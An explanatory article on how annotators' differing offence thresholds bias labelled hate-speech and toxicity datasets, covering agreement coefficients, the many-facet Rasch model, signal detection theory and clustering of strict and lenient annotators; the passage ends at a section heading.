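# Differences in sensitivity to offence among annotators, and the bias they put into labelled social-media datasets

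## How a social-media post comes to be labelled offensive

Software that detects abusive posts learns from examples labelled by people called annotators (also raters, coders or crowd workers). Annotators read posts one at a time and record whether each is, for example, offensive, hateful or acceptable. Developers collect the labels in a dataset, train a program on most of it and test the program on the rest. Annotators differ in how readily they call a post offensive. Some of this difference comes from chance or inattention, but some is systematic, with certain people and groups flagging more of the same material than others do. Software trained on the labels can reproduce these systematic differences. Researchers often call them annotator bias, though the term is awkward where no answer is correct independently of people's judgments.

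### From the post to the classifier

Dataset builders begin by collecting posts, but rarely at random, because so few posts are abusive. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, estimated that abuse makes up less than 1 percent of ordinary online content, but it averaged 36.7 percent across the 63 datasets they reviewed. Builders raise the share by searching for keywords, hashtags or users likely to turn up abuse. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, started from ten German and English hashtags about the European refugee crisis, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. They gathered 13,766 tweets, then removed links, pictures, near-duplicates and unintelligible messages, which left 541.

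Annotators then read the posts, usually without the conversation around them. Only three of the 63 datasets show any sign that annotators saw the whole thread. Experts or trained workers labelled 28 of the datasets, and crowd workers, whom builders recruit online and pay for small tasks, labelled 21. For 27 datasets the builders gave no information about who the annotators were, and for 27 they did not publish the instructions.

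Several annotators label the same post, and the dataset's builders merge their answers into a single gold label, which later users of the dataset treat as correct. Usually the majority decides, most often two votes out of three. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) lists other rules. One team marked a statement as hate speech if a single annotator did, and another called in a third annotator only when the first two disagreed. A post that one annotator in three flags as hateful is therefore labelled acceptable under majority voting but hateful under the single-annotator rule.

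The classifier, a program that assigns labels to new posts, comes last. In HateXplain (2021), a typical dataset, three crowd workers marked each of the 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. For *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on 15,383 of these posts and tested them on about 1,900. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test posts on which its output matches the gold label. The same annotators labelled the training and test posts, so if those annotators share a habit, a classifier that picks it up scores higher.

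Some dataset builders now use a language model for part of the labelling. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had GPT-4o label 125,000 Reddit comments for training and used human annotators for a test set of just under 3,000.

### Offensive, hateful and toxic

Datasets also differ in the term they ask annotators to apply. "Offensive" usually concerns tone. Vidgen and Derczynski group it with rude and disrespectful content, which dataset builders define more by how a post's author speaks than by what they assert. For example, "That was a bloody stupid goal to give away" offends some readers but doesn't attack any group.

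A post is "hateful" if it attacks a group, or a person as a member of one. "People of that religion are all liars" contains no coarse word, but it fits the usual research definitions. It may not, however, meet the European Union's 2008 criminal-law standard, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or origin.

Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, made "toxic" a common label. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. "Nobody here cares what you think" contains no swear word and mentions no group, but it might well make someone leave. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. But *Bye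 Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotators' instructions accepted either one, so a rude remark could count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs only until December 31, 2026. Its influence will last longer, because toxicity benchmarks are usually based on the same annotation scheme.

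The same term can mean different things in different datasets. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that some messages in one well-known hate-speech dataset would not qualify as hate speech under the definitions of two others. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled existing English, French and Greek collections, and their labels had low agreement with the originals. The English and French builders seemed to have used a narrower idea of hate speech, while the Greek builders had been labelling offence.

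Two reasonable people can share a definition of offensiveness and still label the same post differently. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money". One reader takes it as a complaint about public spending, unfair but within ordinary political argument. Another takes it as a slur that casts a whole group as parasites. Both understand the sentence, and they may even agree that it is worse than a grumble and milder than a threat. They differ in how bad a post must seem before they label it offensive, which is each annotator's offence threshold.

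An annotator with a low threshold for offence is strict and flags many posts, while one with a high threshold is lenient and flags few. A lower threshold therefore means higher sensitivity. (In medical testing, sensitivity means the share of true cases a test detects.) Posts can be pictured on a line from harmless to vicious, with each annotator's threshold as a point on it. The Rasch model, a statistical tool long used in educational testing, estimates these positions as numbers. Real annotators don't fit this picture exactly, because they also disagree about the order of the posts.

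### What an agreement figure measures

Dataset builders usually report how often their annotators agreed. When most posts are harmless, the plain percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Two people who each flag a tenth of the posts at random will agree on about 82 percent of them, because both will leave 81 percent unflagged and both will flag 1 percent.

The usual remedy is a coefficient that discounts chance. The general form of the most common one, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets it out, is

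$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each label occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement no better than chance gives 0, and a negative value means that annotators disagree more than chance would have them do.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower the score. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images, two annotators gave the same yes-or-no label to 96.0 percent of the images, but alpha was only 0.562. These figures imply that the annotators would disagree on about 9 percent of the images by chance, which happens when roughly 95 percent of all labels are the same. In such a lopsided set, agreement on the common label adds little to alpha because most of it is expected by chance.

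Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least .80, or .66 where some uncertainty does no harm. Labels for offence and hate seldom get there:

| Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: six researchers, 541 German tweets, hate speech or not | alpha .38 |
| Ross and colleagues: 56 lay participants, 20 tweets, three questions | alpha .18 to .29 |
| *Explain the Flag*: hate speech in English, Greek and French | alpha .54, .65 and .74 |
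| Schouten and colleagues: possible toxicity in six languages | Fleiss's kappa .32 to .60 |

Fleiss's kappa is a related coefficient on the same scale, but the rows of the table are only loosely comparable because the posts and questions differ. Ross and colleagues showed some of their lay participants Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and agreement did not consistently improve. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one earlier study with a coefficient of 0.982, and places hate-speech labelling somewhere between tasks with one true answer and matters of taste such as favourite ice cream.

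### Careless, confused, or working to another threshold

A low alpha has several possible causes. Annotators may be clicking without reading. They may be confused, by unclear instructions or by a post with two meanings. Or they may read carefully, understand perfectly and apply different thresholds. The coefficient is no help in choosing between these explanations, as an invented case with 100 posts makes plain:

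| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Carla and Dan | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Each pair disagrees on 20 posts and assigns 60 flags in total, so alpha is the same for both, a little over 0.5. Anna and Ben flag equally often, and each flags some posts the other doesn't, as two slightly careless people would. Carla is strict and Dan is lenient, so she flags every post he does and twice as many in total. A reader can see this difference between the pairs in the individual labels but can't recover it from alpha.

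HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that had decided their labels, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues used the highlights to check whether annotators who disagreed had noticed the same things. They looked at posts that every annotator had labelled either "hate speech" or "offensive", but on which the annotators had not all chosen the same label. Among pairs of annotators with different labels, 73.1 percent had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. This suggests that careless reading was not the cause, and it is consistent with annotators having different thresholds. The disagreement could also reflect confusion, because two people can highlight the same insult and be equally unsure where the instructions draw the line between the two categories. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge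 that three votes per post are too few to distinguish a difference in threshold from noise.

Schouten and colleagues had three annotators review their disagreements about what 47 English comments implied and sort them by cause. All three had given identical answers on between 34 and 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside compatible answers, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question, and most of the remaining disagreements came from differences in perspective. All three already considered these comments toxic, however, so the exercise doesn't explain why people disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

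Another approach is to ask the same person the same question twice, since a stable threshold should produce a stable answer, while a guess or a misreading should not. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people labelled 50 posts as offensive or not, then repeated the task two weeks later. Two different people agreed 68.3 percent of the time, and the same person agreed with their own earlier answer only 74.4 percent of the time. If the annotators had been interchangeable, they would have contradicted each other about as often as they contradicted themselves, so the gap of about six points is a rough measure of how much disagreement came from lasting differences between people. By that estimate, these differences account for about a fifth of the disagreement between annotators, and inconsistency in individuals' own answers accounts for the rest.

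I would not carry that fraction over to ordinary posts.

The researchers had deliberately chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, and the study included only 16 people. The results also failed to support the wider proposal by Abercrombie and colleagues that an item is subjective when annotators disagree with one another but each repeats their own label, and ambiguous when annotators change their own labels. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their sorting was not significantly related to the agreement figures, and they often disagreed with each other.

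### Bias without a correct answer

In statistics, bias is a systematic departure from a true value, as with a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. In everyday speech it means prejudice. Neither sense is easy to apply to offence, because there is no independent measure of offensiveness against which to check an annotator's labels. Vidgen and Derczynski describe agreement about abuse as something people construct together, and report that some researchers now ask who should decide the label instead of which label is correct.

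The word "bias" has a clear meaning as long as the speaker says what it is measured against. That could be the majority of the annotator pool (all the people who labelled the dataset), a written rule, or the view of the group that a post is about. The choice can change who counts as biased. Suppose an annotator regularly flags remarks like the one about refugees and money, and most of the pool lets them pass. Measured against the pool, this annotator is biased towards flagging. If most refugees would flag the remarks too, then measured against their view, the annotator is not biased and the pool is biased towards letting the remarks pass.

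In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) avoid the term "annotator bias". They object that readers can take it in either the statistical or the social sense, and that it suggests a ground truth which does not exist for hate speech. They prefer "annotator sensitivity", which they define as a person's greater likelihood of assigning a particular label, relative to the rest of the pool. This definition does not imply that the person has made an error.

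The term "sensitivity" is not neutral, as Sachdeva and colleagues admit. Calling annotators "sensitive" invites the complaint that some are too sensitive. Sachdeva and colleagues welcome sensitivity that helps minority communities against hate speech but reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. Separating warranted from unwarranted sensitivity in this way requires a standard from outside the labels.

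### Noise and skew

How much harm different thresholds do depends on their pattern. Let $t$ be the threshold that a chosen reference implies. Annotator $j$ then has the threshold

$$t_j = t + b + e_j$$

where $b$ is a shift common to the whole pool and $e_j$ is the annotator's personal deviation from it. If the personal deviations are independent and builders assign posts at random, strict and lenient annotators tend to cancel out. The typical error of an average over $n$ annotators shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nine annotators bring it down to a third of what one would give. This is noise. The common shift $b$ is skew, and it stays the same size however many people from that pool take part. A larger pool of the same kind only reproduces it more precisely.

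Classifiers respond very differently to random and systematic labelling errors. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, using a simulation in which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, because they contained no pattern. It scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, so the ordinary test, which uses coders' labels, understated its quality.

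When a simulated coder was made to overuse one label, much as a strict annotator overuses "offensive" by the standard of a more lenient reference, the network learned the overuse too. Where agreement was low, the ordinary test overstated the network's quality, because reproducing the coder's habit raised its score. When the features were only weakly related to the true labels, scores could be inflated even at high agreement, with a kappa above 0.8, the level that many researchers took as proof of good data.

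A pool of annotators can be close to the reference on most posts but much stricter on one topic or dialect. A classifier trained on their labels can then learn to associate the words in those posts with offensiveness. This skew may look negligible when averaged over all posts, even though it affects people who write in that dialect every time they post.

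## Measuring how strict or lenient an annotator is

The simplest way to look for strict annotators is to count the posts each one flags, but annotators usually read different posts, so the count also depends on the batch. Suppose Eva and Finn label 20 posts each, and Eva flags 12 while Finn flags 6. Finn can still be the stricter of the two. If 15 of Eva's posts were ones that nearly everybody flags, she left at least three of those unflagged. If only three of Finn's posts were like that and the rest were mild, he flagged at least three that most people would leave alone.

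Random assignment makes batches alike on average, but a batch of 20 can easily be unusual. Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark different candidates. In the late 1980s John Linacre extended the Rasch model to cover examiners' judgments, and researchers later applied this version, the many-facet Rasch model, to hate speech.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Let annotator $j$ answer survey question $i$ about post $n$ by choosing from ordered responses, such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", where a higher response always means more hateful. If $p_k$ is the probability of response $k$ and $p_{k-1}$ the probability of the response just below it, then

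$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator goes one step further, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree". The terms on the right all lie on one scale, in units called logits:

- $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the post. A higher value makes every hateful response more likely.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a post must be before people tend to answer in the hateful direction. A question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about negative sentiment.
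- $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity parameter.
- $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of the step from response $k-1$ to response $k$, since the step to "strongly agree" may be larger than the step to "agree".

Because the model subtracts $\alpha_j$, a high severity makes the annotator less likely to rate a post as hateful. **An annotator with high severity is therefore lenient**, the reverse of what the word suggests. The term makes more sense in an examination, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks, but here a high mark means that the post is hateful.

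With a yes/no label there is only one step, and the model becomes easy to work out by hand. If the question and step terms are zero, the probability of a flag is $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\theta})$:

| Post | Strict annotator, α = −1 | α = 0 | Lenient annotator, α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, θ = −3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Borderline, θ = 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Vicious, θ = +3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

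The annotators differ most on the borderline post, but the strict annotator's odds of flagging are about 7.4 times the lenient one's in every row. This is because subtracting one annotator's equation from the other's cancels the post's $\theta$ and leaves only the gap between the two severities, which is 2 logits here, and $e^2$ is about 7.4. If the model holds, a comparison between two annotators therefore doesn't depend on which posts they read, whereas a comparison of raw counts does.

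### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built a dataset around this model. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. About 11,000 people in the United States labelled them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator read 26 comments, which typically took 49 minutes, and earned $7.

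The researchers first defined the scale. On the hateful side of neutral, it runs from bias through hostility, dehumanization and violence to calls for genocide. On the other side are counterspeech, which answers hateful posts, and supportive speech about a group. Annotators answered ten questions rather than placing comments on this scale themselves. The questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech. Annotators who saw no reference to a group in a comment skipped most of the questions.

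The estimated difficulties rose in a plausible order, from sentiment (−2.62) through insult (−0.94), dehumanization (0.61), hate speech (0.86) and violence (2.22) to genocide (3.11). A comment that called its targets "human cockroaches" scored 1.51. These figures imply that an annotator with a severity of 0 has a probability of about 0.66 of calling that comment hate speech, but only 0.17 of reading it as a call for genocide. For a more lenient annotator, with a severity of +1, the probability of calling it hate speech falls to 0.41.

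A computer program estimates all the terms together by searching for the values that best fit the recorded answers. The comment's score is its $\theta$, which doesn't include annotator severity because that is a separate term, $\alpha$. For example, two comments might each get a "yes" from half of their annotators on a single yes/no question. If one comment's annotators all have a severity of +1, its $\theta$ must be +1 for the odds of a "yes" to be even. If the other comment's annotators all have a severity of −1, its $\theta$ is −1. The two comments would look equally hateful in a vote count, but their scores in the model are two logits apart.

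In the corpus, the share of annotators who called a comment hate speech accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in its score. The other nine questions account for part of the rest. In *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, a user asked why "white people are trash" and "that kenyan girl is gorgeous" were both labelled "not hate speech". One of the corpus's makers pointed to the continuous scores, which are 0.46 for the insult, in the region of mild hate speech, and −4.28 for the compliment.

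### Why annotators must share some posts

If two teams label entirely separate sets of comments and one team flags more, its comments may be worse or its members may be stricter. The model fits both explanations equally well, because raising the offensiveness $\theta$ of every comment in that team's set by 1 and the leniency $\alpha$ of every member by 1 leaves each difference $\theta - \alpha$, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged.

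Shared comments remove this freedom, because a comment that both teams have read can have only one $\theta$. Two annotators can be compared even if they have no comment in common. If Eva and Finn have both read one comment, and Finn and a third annotator have both read another, the model can compare Eva with the third annotator through Finn. A comparison based on only one or two comments is unreliable, however, so designers try to include many shared comments.

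Kennedy and colleagues linked annotators through the comments they shared. They gave each ordinary comment to four annotators, in varying combinations, and added six comments from a common reference set to each batch of 20 ordinary ones. This connected all the annotators and comments in a single network, with no two points more than six links apart.

The reference set consists of 70 comments that the researchers chose by hand to illustrate the levels of the scale. Each received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, so the model can estimate its hatefulness precisely, and a new annotator's departures from the expected answers are then evidence of how strict or lenient that annotator is. The six comments in a batch came from six different levels, excluding neutral, so no annotator could receive only mild comments, which would have shown little about how that person rates vicious ones.

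Kennedy and colleagues report a rater separation reliability of 0.94, which is the share of the variation in estimated severities that comes from real differences between annotators rather than estimation error. This suggests that annotators differ a good deal and that 26 comments are enough to place a person on the scale. The figure may be somewhat too high, because a person's ten answers about one comment are not independent. Kennedy and colleagues plan to use a model that allows for this. Each person also took part in only one sitting, so the figure doesn't show whether severity lasts, and the people who relabelled posts for Abercrombie and colleagues often changed their answers.

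Even in a perfectly linked network, adding the same amount to every $\theta$ and every $\alpha$ in the corpus changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention. In the notation used earlier for noise and skew, the model can estimate each annotator's personal deviation $e_j$ but not the shift $b$ that the whole pool shares. The adjusted scores therefore still reflect the pool's average outlook. More than 80 percent of this pool identified as White, according to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022).

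### Consistency in place of agreement

Sachdeva and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on all ten questions, which is poor agreement by the usual standard. But the Rasch model predicts that a strict and a lenient annotator will give different answers about the same comment, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either is unreliable. The model requires each annotator to be consistent, which makes it possible to distinguish careless annotators from unusually strict or lenient ones.

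The main check is a statistic called the infit mean-square. It is the sum of the squared differences between an annotator's answers and those the model predicts for someone of that severity, divided by the sum that ordinary randomness would produce. The expected value is 1. A lenient person who passes everything except the worst comments gets a high severity but an infit near 1. Someone who flags compliments but passes threats gets an infit well above 1, whatever their severity. A value far below 1 is also suspicious, since it can mean the person kept choosing the same response.

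Kennedy and colleagues removed annotators whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also removed those who had identified a targeted group in fewer than a fifth of their comments. The researchers expected annotators to identify a group in about 18 of their 26 comments, but a cluster of annotators had done so in only one comment. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so annotators who skipped the group question could earn the same amount in less time.

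These two checks removed 24 percent of the annotators, and further ones reduced the total from 11,143 to 7,619. One of the further checks removed people with extreme severity. Some of them were probably clicking at random, but others may have been careful annotators with very high or very low thresholds. The remaining annotators therefore likely vary less in severity than the full group did.

### Telling bad posts from harmless ones

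Severity is an annotator's threshold for labelling a post as bad, which is separate from how well that person distinguishes bad posts from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and applied to tasks such as reading radar screens, measures both. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), written at a large technology company, applies the theory to people who label posts for bullying.

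In this theory, each post leaves the annotator with an impression of how bad it is. Impressions of harmless posts form a bell curve centred on 0. Impressions of bad posts form a second curve of the same width, centred on $d'$ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The annotator flags a post when the impression exceeds a threshold $t$. A large $d'$ means that the curves hardly overlap and the annotator can tell the two kinds of post apart easily. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

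$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - d')$$

A false alarm is a flag on a harmless post, and a miss is a bad post left unflagged. Solving the equations for $t$ and $d'$ gives both values from an annotator's error rates. Three invented annotators, who each label 100 bad and 100 harmless posts, show what this adds:

| | Bad posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | All flags | d′ | Threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves |
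|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 85 | 15 | 100 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Henrik | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ingrid | 95 | 34 | 129 | 2.1 | −0.6 |

Greta and Henrik flag equally often and are neither strict nor lenient, but Greta distinguishes the posts well and Henrik does no better than chance. Ingrid distinguishes them as well as Greta does but has a lower threshold for flagging. The many-facet Rasch model would give Greta and Henrik similar severities, because it has no term for how well an annotator distinguishes between posts. Only Henrik's infit statistic would show that he distinguishes them poorly.

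König and Heine (2023), in *Learning to detect sexism*, measured both quantities in an experiment. They randomly assigned 73 people to watch a video of about a quarter of an hour on subtle sexism, overt sexism or, as a control, conspiracy theories. Everyone then rated short scenes, including six that experts had judged sexist and six that they had judged not sexist. The last two columns below follow from the pooled rates:

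| Video | Sexist scenes called sexist | Other scenes called sexist | d′ | Threshold from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 65.9% | 30.4% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Overt sexism | 74.3% | 43.1% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Subtle sexism | 87.8% | 39.7% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The video on subtle sexism made viewers much more likely to detect sexist scenes. But König and Heine found that these viewers were not more accurate overall, because they also saw more sexism where the experts saw none. The pooled rates do suggest some gain in $d'$, and a study of this size could easily miss a real gain. The video on overt sexism more clearly shifted viewers' threshold, since they called more scenes of both kinds sexist and were no better at telling them apart.

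When bad posts are rare, lowering the threshold flags many more harmless posts for each extra bad one caught. If 1 percent of 10,000 posts are bad, Greta, at her rates, would catch 85 of them and flag 1,485 harmless ones. Ingrid would catch ten more bad posts and flag another 1,881 harmless ones. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) warns that lowering the threshold can produce orders of magnitude more false positives than true ones.

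In practice, most harmless posts are far easier to judge than this example supposes. *Fairness On The Ground* points out that nobody flags "Happy birthday!" Adding such posts to a batch lowers an annotator's false alarm rate, which changes the estimates of $t$ and $d'$ even if the annotator judges difficult posts the same way as before. The two-curve picture also fails if a third group of posts is truly ambiguous. A low $d'$ is hard to interpret, because it can come from a difficult task, from mistakes, or from an annotator who cares too little about certain people's posts to read them closely.

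Unlike the Rasch model, signal detection theory also needs a list of which posts are actually bad. At the technology company, an expert in the written policy supplied this list, so a false alarm is a post that the annotator marked as bad but the expert judged acceptable under the policy.

### One scale and one threshold

Severity has a clear meaning only if annotators roughly agree on which posts are more offensive than others. Suppose one annotator minds slurs but hardly notices politely worded contempt, and another does the reverse. Each is strict about posts that the other lets through, so a single severity score can't describe how they differ.

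Some evidence supports using a single scale of hatefulness. The fit statistics for all ten questions lay within the range Kennedy and colleagues had set as acceptable, and average scores in the reference set rose from level to level as planned. However, hostility and dehumanization scored close together, as did violence and genocide. The correlations between the questions give weaker support. All were positive, but they ranged from 0.31 to 0.93. They should have been roughly equal if every question reflected a single quantity equally well, because Kennedy and colleagues used a type of correlation that allows for some answers being rarer than others. The highest correlation was between violence and genocide, which suggests that these two questions have something in common beyond general hatefulness.

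The good fit is also partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. They fitted the model four times, removing more annotators and merging more response options as they went. Several questions, including the one on genocide, went from five possible answers to two. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*, this follows the Rasch tradition, in which researchers keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the annotators or the concept. But adjusting the data this way means that the final fit is not an independent test of whether hatefulness has one dimension.

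The model also assigns each annotator a single severity for all topics. An annotator might have a severity of −1 for comments about religion and +1 for comments about gender. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the estimate would be near 0, and the model would predict that this person flags half of the borderline comments on either topic. The true figures would be 73 percent for religion and 27 percent for gender, and adjusting for a severity of 0 would correct neither. Sachdeva and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which an annotator's severity can shift with the group that a comment targets. Researchers can add terms to the model for such shifts, but estimating them takes enough ratings per person on each topic, and 26 comments provide few.

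If all the annotators are stricter or more lenient about one kind of comment, the shift is harder to detect because it becomes part of those comments' scores. In the Berkeley corpus, comments from Twitter scored lower than those from YouTube and Reddit. Kennedy and colleagues could not tell whether the tweets were milder, perhaps because Twitter had already removed the worst ones, or whether annotators read tweets differently.

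## Strict and lenient clusters found from the labels alone

The Rasch model gives each annotator a position on a continuous scale. Other researchers sort annotators into groups instead, using only each person's anonymous identifier and labels. If a group shares a standard, a dataset's builders can correct for it or preserve it as a separate point of view, even if they know nothing else about the annotators.

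Much of this work relies on one collection, from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), because few large datasets keep each annotator's own labels. It contains about 115,700 comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. At least ten crowd workers read each comment and judged whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. About a third of the comments were a random sample, and the majority of workers saw an attack in 0.9 percent of them. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and the majority saw an attack in 16.9 percent of those.

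Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement, but alpha reached only 0.45. They also removed the workers, about 2 percent, who got fewer than 70 percent of the test questions right. The test questions balanced attacks and harmless comments, so someone who clicked "not an attack" every time would have failed. In the published data, 4,053 annotators labelled an average of about 340 comments each.

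### Two error rates for each annotator

Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, compare each annotator's labels with the gold labels in a small table called a confusion matrix. For annotator $i$ it is

$$M_i=\begin{pmatrix}1-p_i & p_i\\ o_i & 1-o_i\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row covers posts with a neutral gold label, and $p_i$, the "pessimistic" score, is the share of them that the annotator flagged. The bottom row covers abusive posts, and $o_i$, the "optimistic" score, is the share that the annotator did not flag. These are the false alarm and miss rates of signal detection theory, with the gold label in place of an expert's list. A strict annotator has a high $p_i$ and a low $o_i$.

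The distance between two annotators is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of their matrices. Since each rate appears twice in a matrix, this equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the ordinary distance between their points on a plot of $p$ against $o$. Clustering the matrices is therefore the same as clustering the points on that plot.

Wich and colleagues applied the method to four datasets:

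| Posts | Annotators | Neutral posts flagged | Abusive posts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tweets, prejudice against East Asians | 26 | 4.2% | 21% |
| 6,567 Reddit posts, misogyny | 6 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 40,000 Reddit posts, derogatory use of slurs | 20 | 16% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, personal attacks | 4,053 | 8% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that the annotators of the slur dataset were stricter than the gold label and that those of the other datasets were more lenient. In the slur dataset, one annotator was much stricter than the rest, and five more formed a group that flagged 20 to 60 percent of the neutral posts.

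For the Wikipedia comments, the conclusion depends on comparing percentages of very different totals. Out of 1,000 comments, a majority vote labels about 117 as attacks and 883 as neutral. At the average rates, an annotator would leave 26 of the attacks unflagged but flag 71 of the neutral comments, making 162 flags in total. By this count, the annotators were stricter than the gold label, because a majority vote discards flags that only a few people raise.

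The method is more informative for comparing annotators with each other. Of the Wikipedia annotators, 2,190 had given their age, gender, education and first language. The last two columns below follow from the error rates, by the formulas for $d'$ (how well people tell bad posts from harmless ones) and the threshold:

| Annotators | Neutral comments flagged | Attacks passed | d′ | Threshold from the midpoint |
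|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–30 | 8.5% | 23.4% | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| Aged 45–60 | 14.6% | 12.6% | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| Men | 9.0% | 19.9% | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Women | 10.7% | 19.2% | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| Native English speakers | 9.3% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Non-native speakers | 11.7% | 20.4% | 2.0 | 0.18 |

The age gap is mostly a difference in threshold, since the older group flagged more attacks and more non-attacks but was about as good as the younger group at telling them apart. Women were also stricter than men, but by a much smaller margin. Al Kuwatly and colleagues did not find this gender gap when they compared classifiers trained on demographic subgroups of the same annotators. Non-native speakers had nearly the same threshold as native speakers but disagreed with the gold label more often in both directions. They may have misread some comments, or their idea of a personal attack may differ from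 the majority's.

### Whether strict annotators share a standard

Annotators in a strict group could share a common standard, or they could flag too much for unrelated reasons. To find out which, Wich and colleagues classed the Wikipedia annotators as strict if $p$ was at least three times $o$, lenient if $o$ was at least three times $p$, and medium otherwise. This gave 1,312 strict, 1,708 lenient and 1,033 medium annotators.

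The researchers took the comments that all three groups had labelled and used the majority vote within each group as that group's label. They trained one classifier per group and tested it on new comments against the labels of every group. The scores are F1 for the abusive class:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct flags}}{2\times\text{correct flags}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

A perfect classifier scores 100 percent.

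| Trained on labels from | Tested on strict labels | Tested on medium labels | Tested on lenient labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotators | 80.2 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Medium annotators | 73.5 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| Lenient annotators | 64.3 | 74.4 | 87.5 |

A classifier can't learn a pattern from random flags, so the high scores on the classifiers' own groups suggest that strict and lenient annotators each followed a fairly coherent standard, at least once a majority vote had smoothed out individual lapses. The standards also differed enough that the strict-trained classifier lost 9 points on lenient labels and the lenient-trained one lost 23 points on strict labels.

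Wich and colleagues infer that the groups hold two different perspectives on abusive language, but the same result could arise if everyone ranked the comments identically and differed only in how many they flagged. Suppose strict annotators flag the worst 20 of 100 comments and lenient annotators the worst 10. A classifier that matched the lenient labels perfectly would make 10 correct flags and 10 misses on the strict labels, for an F1 of 67 percent. The medium group's results also suggest a continuum more than separate types, since the classifier trained on that group's labels did slightly better on the lenient group's labels than on the medium group's.

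The gold label is also a problem. In the Wikipedia data it is the majority vote of the annotators under study, so each person is judged partly against their own vote. In the other three datasets, an expert chose the gold label only when a post's two annotators disagreed. If both flagged a post that an outsider would not flag, neither was counted as making a false alarm. The method therefore cannot detect a shift that all the annotators share, and neither can the Rasch model.

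Wich and colleagues also used the same labels both to sort the annotators and to build each group's standard. An average annotator read only about 40 comments that the majority called attacks, so chance alone would typically move the optimistic score by six or seven percentage points. Some annotators therefore landed in a group by chance, and the labels that put them there also helped set the group's standard, which may have widened the gaps between the groups. Sorting annotators on half of their comments and building the group labels from the other half would remove the problem.

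### Grouping annotators by agreement

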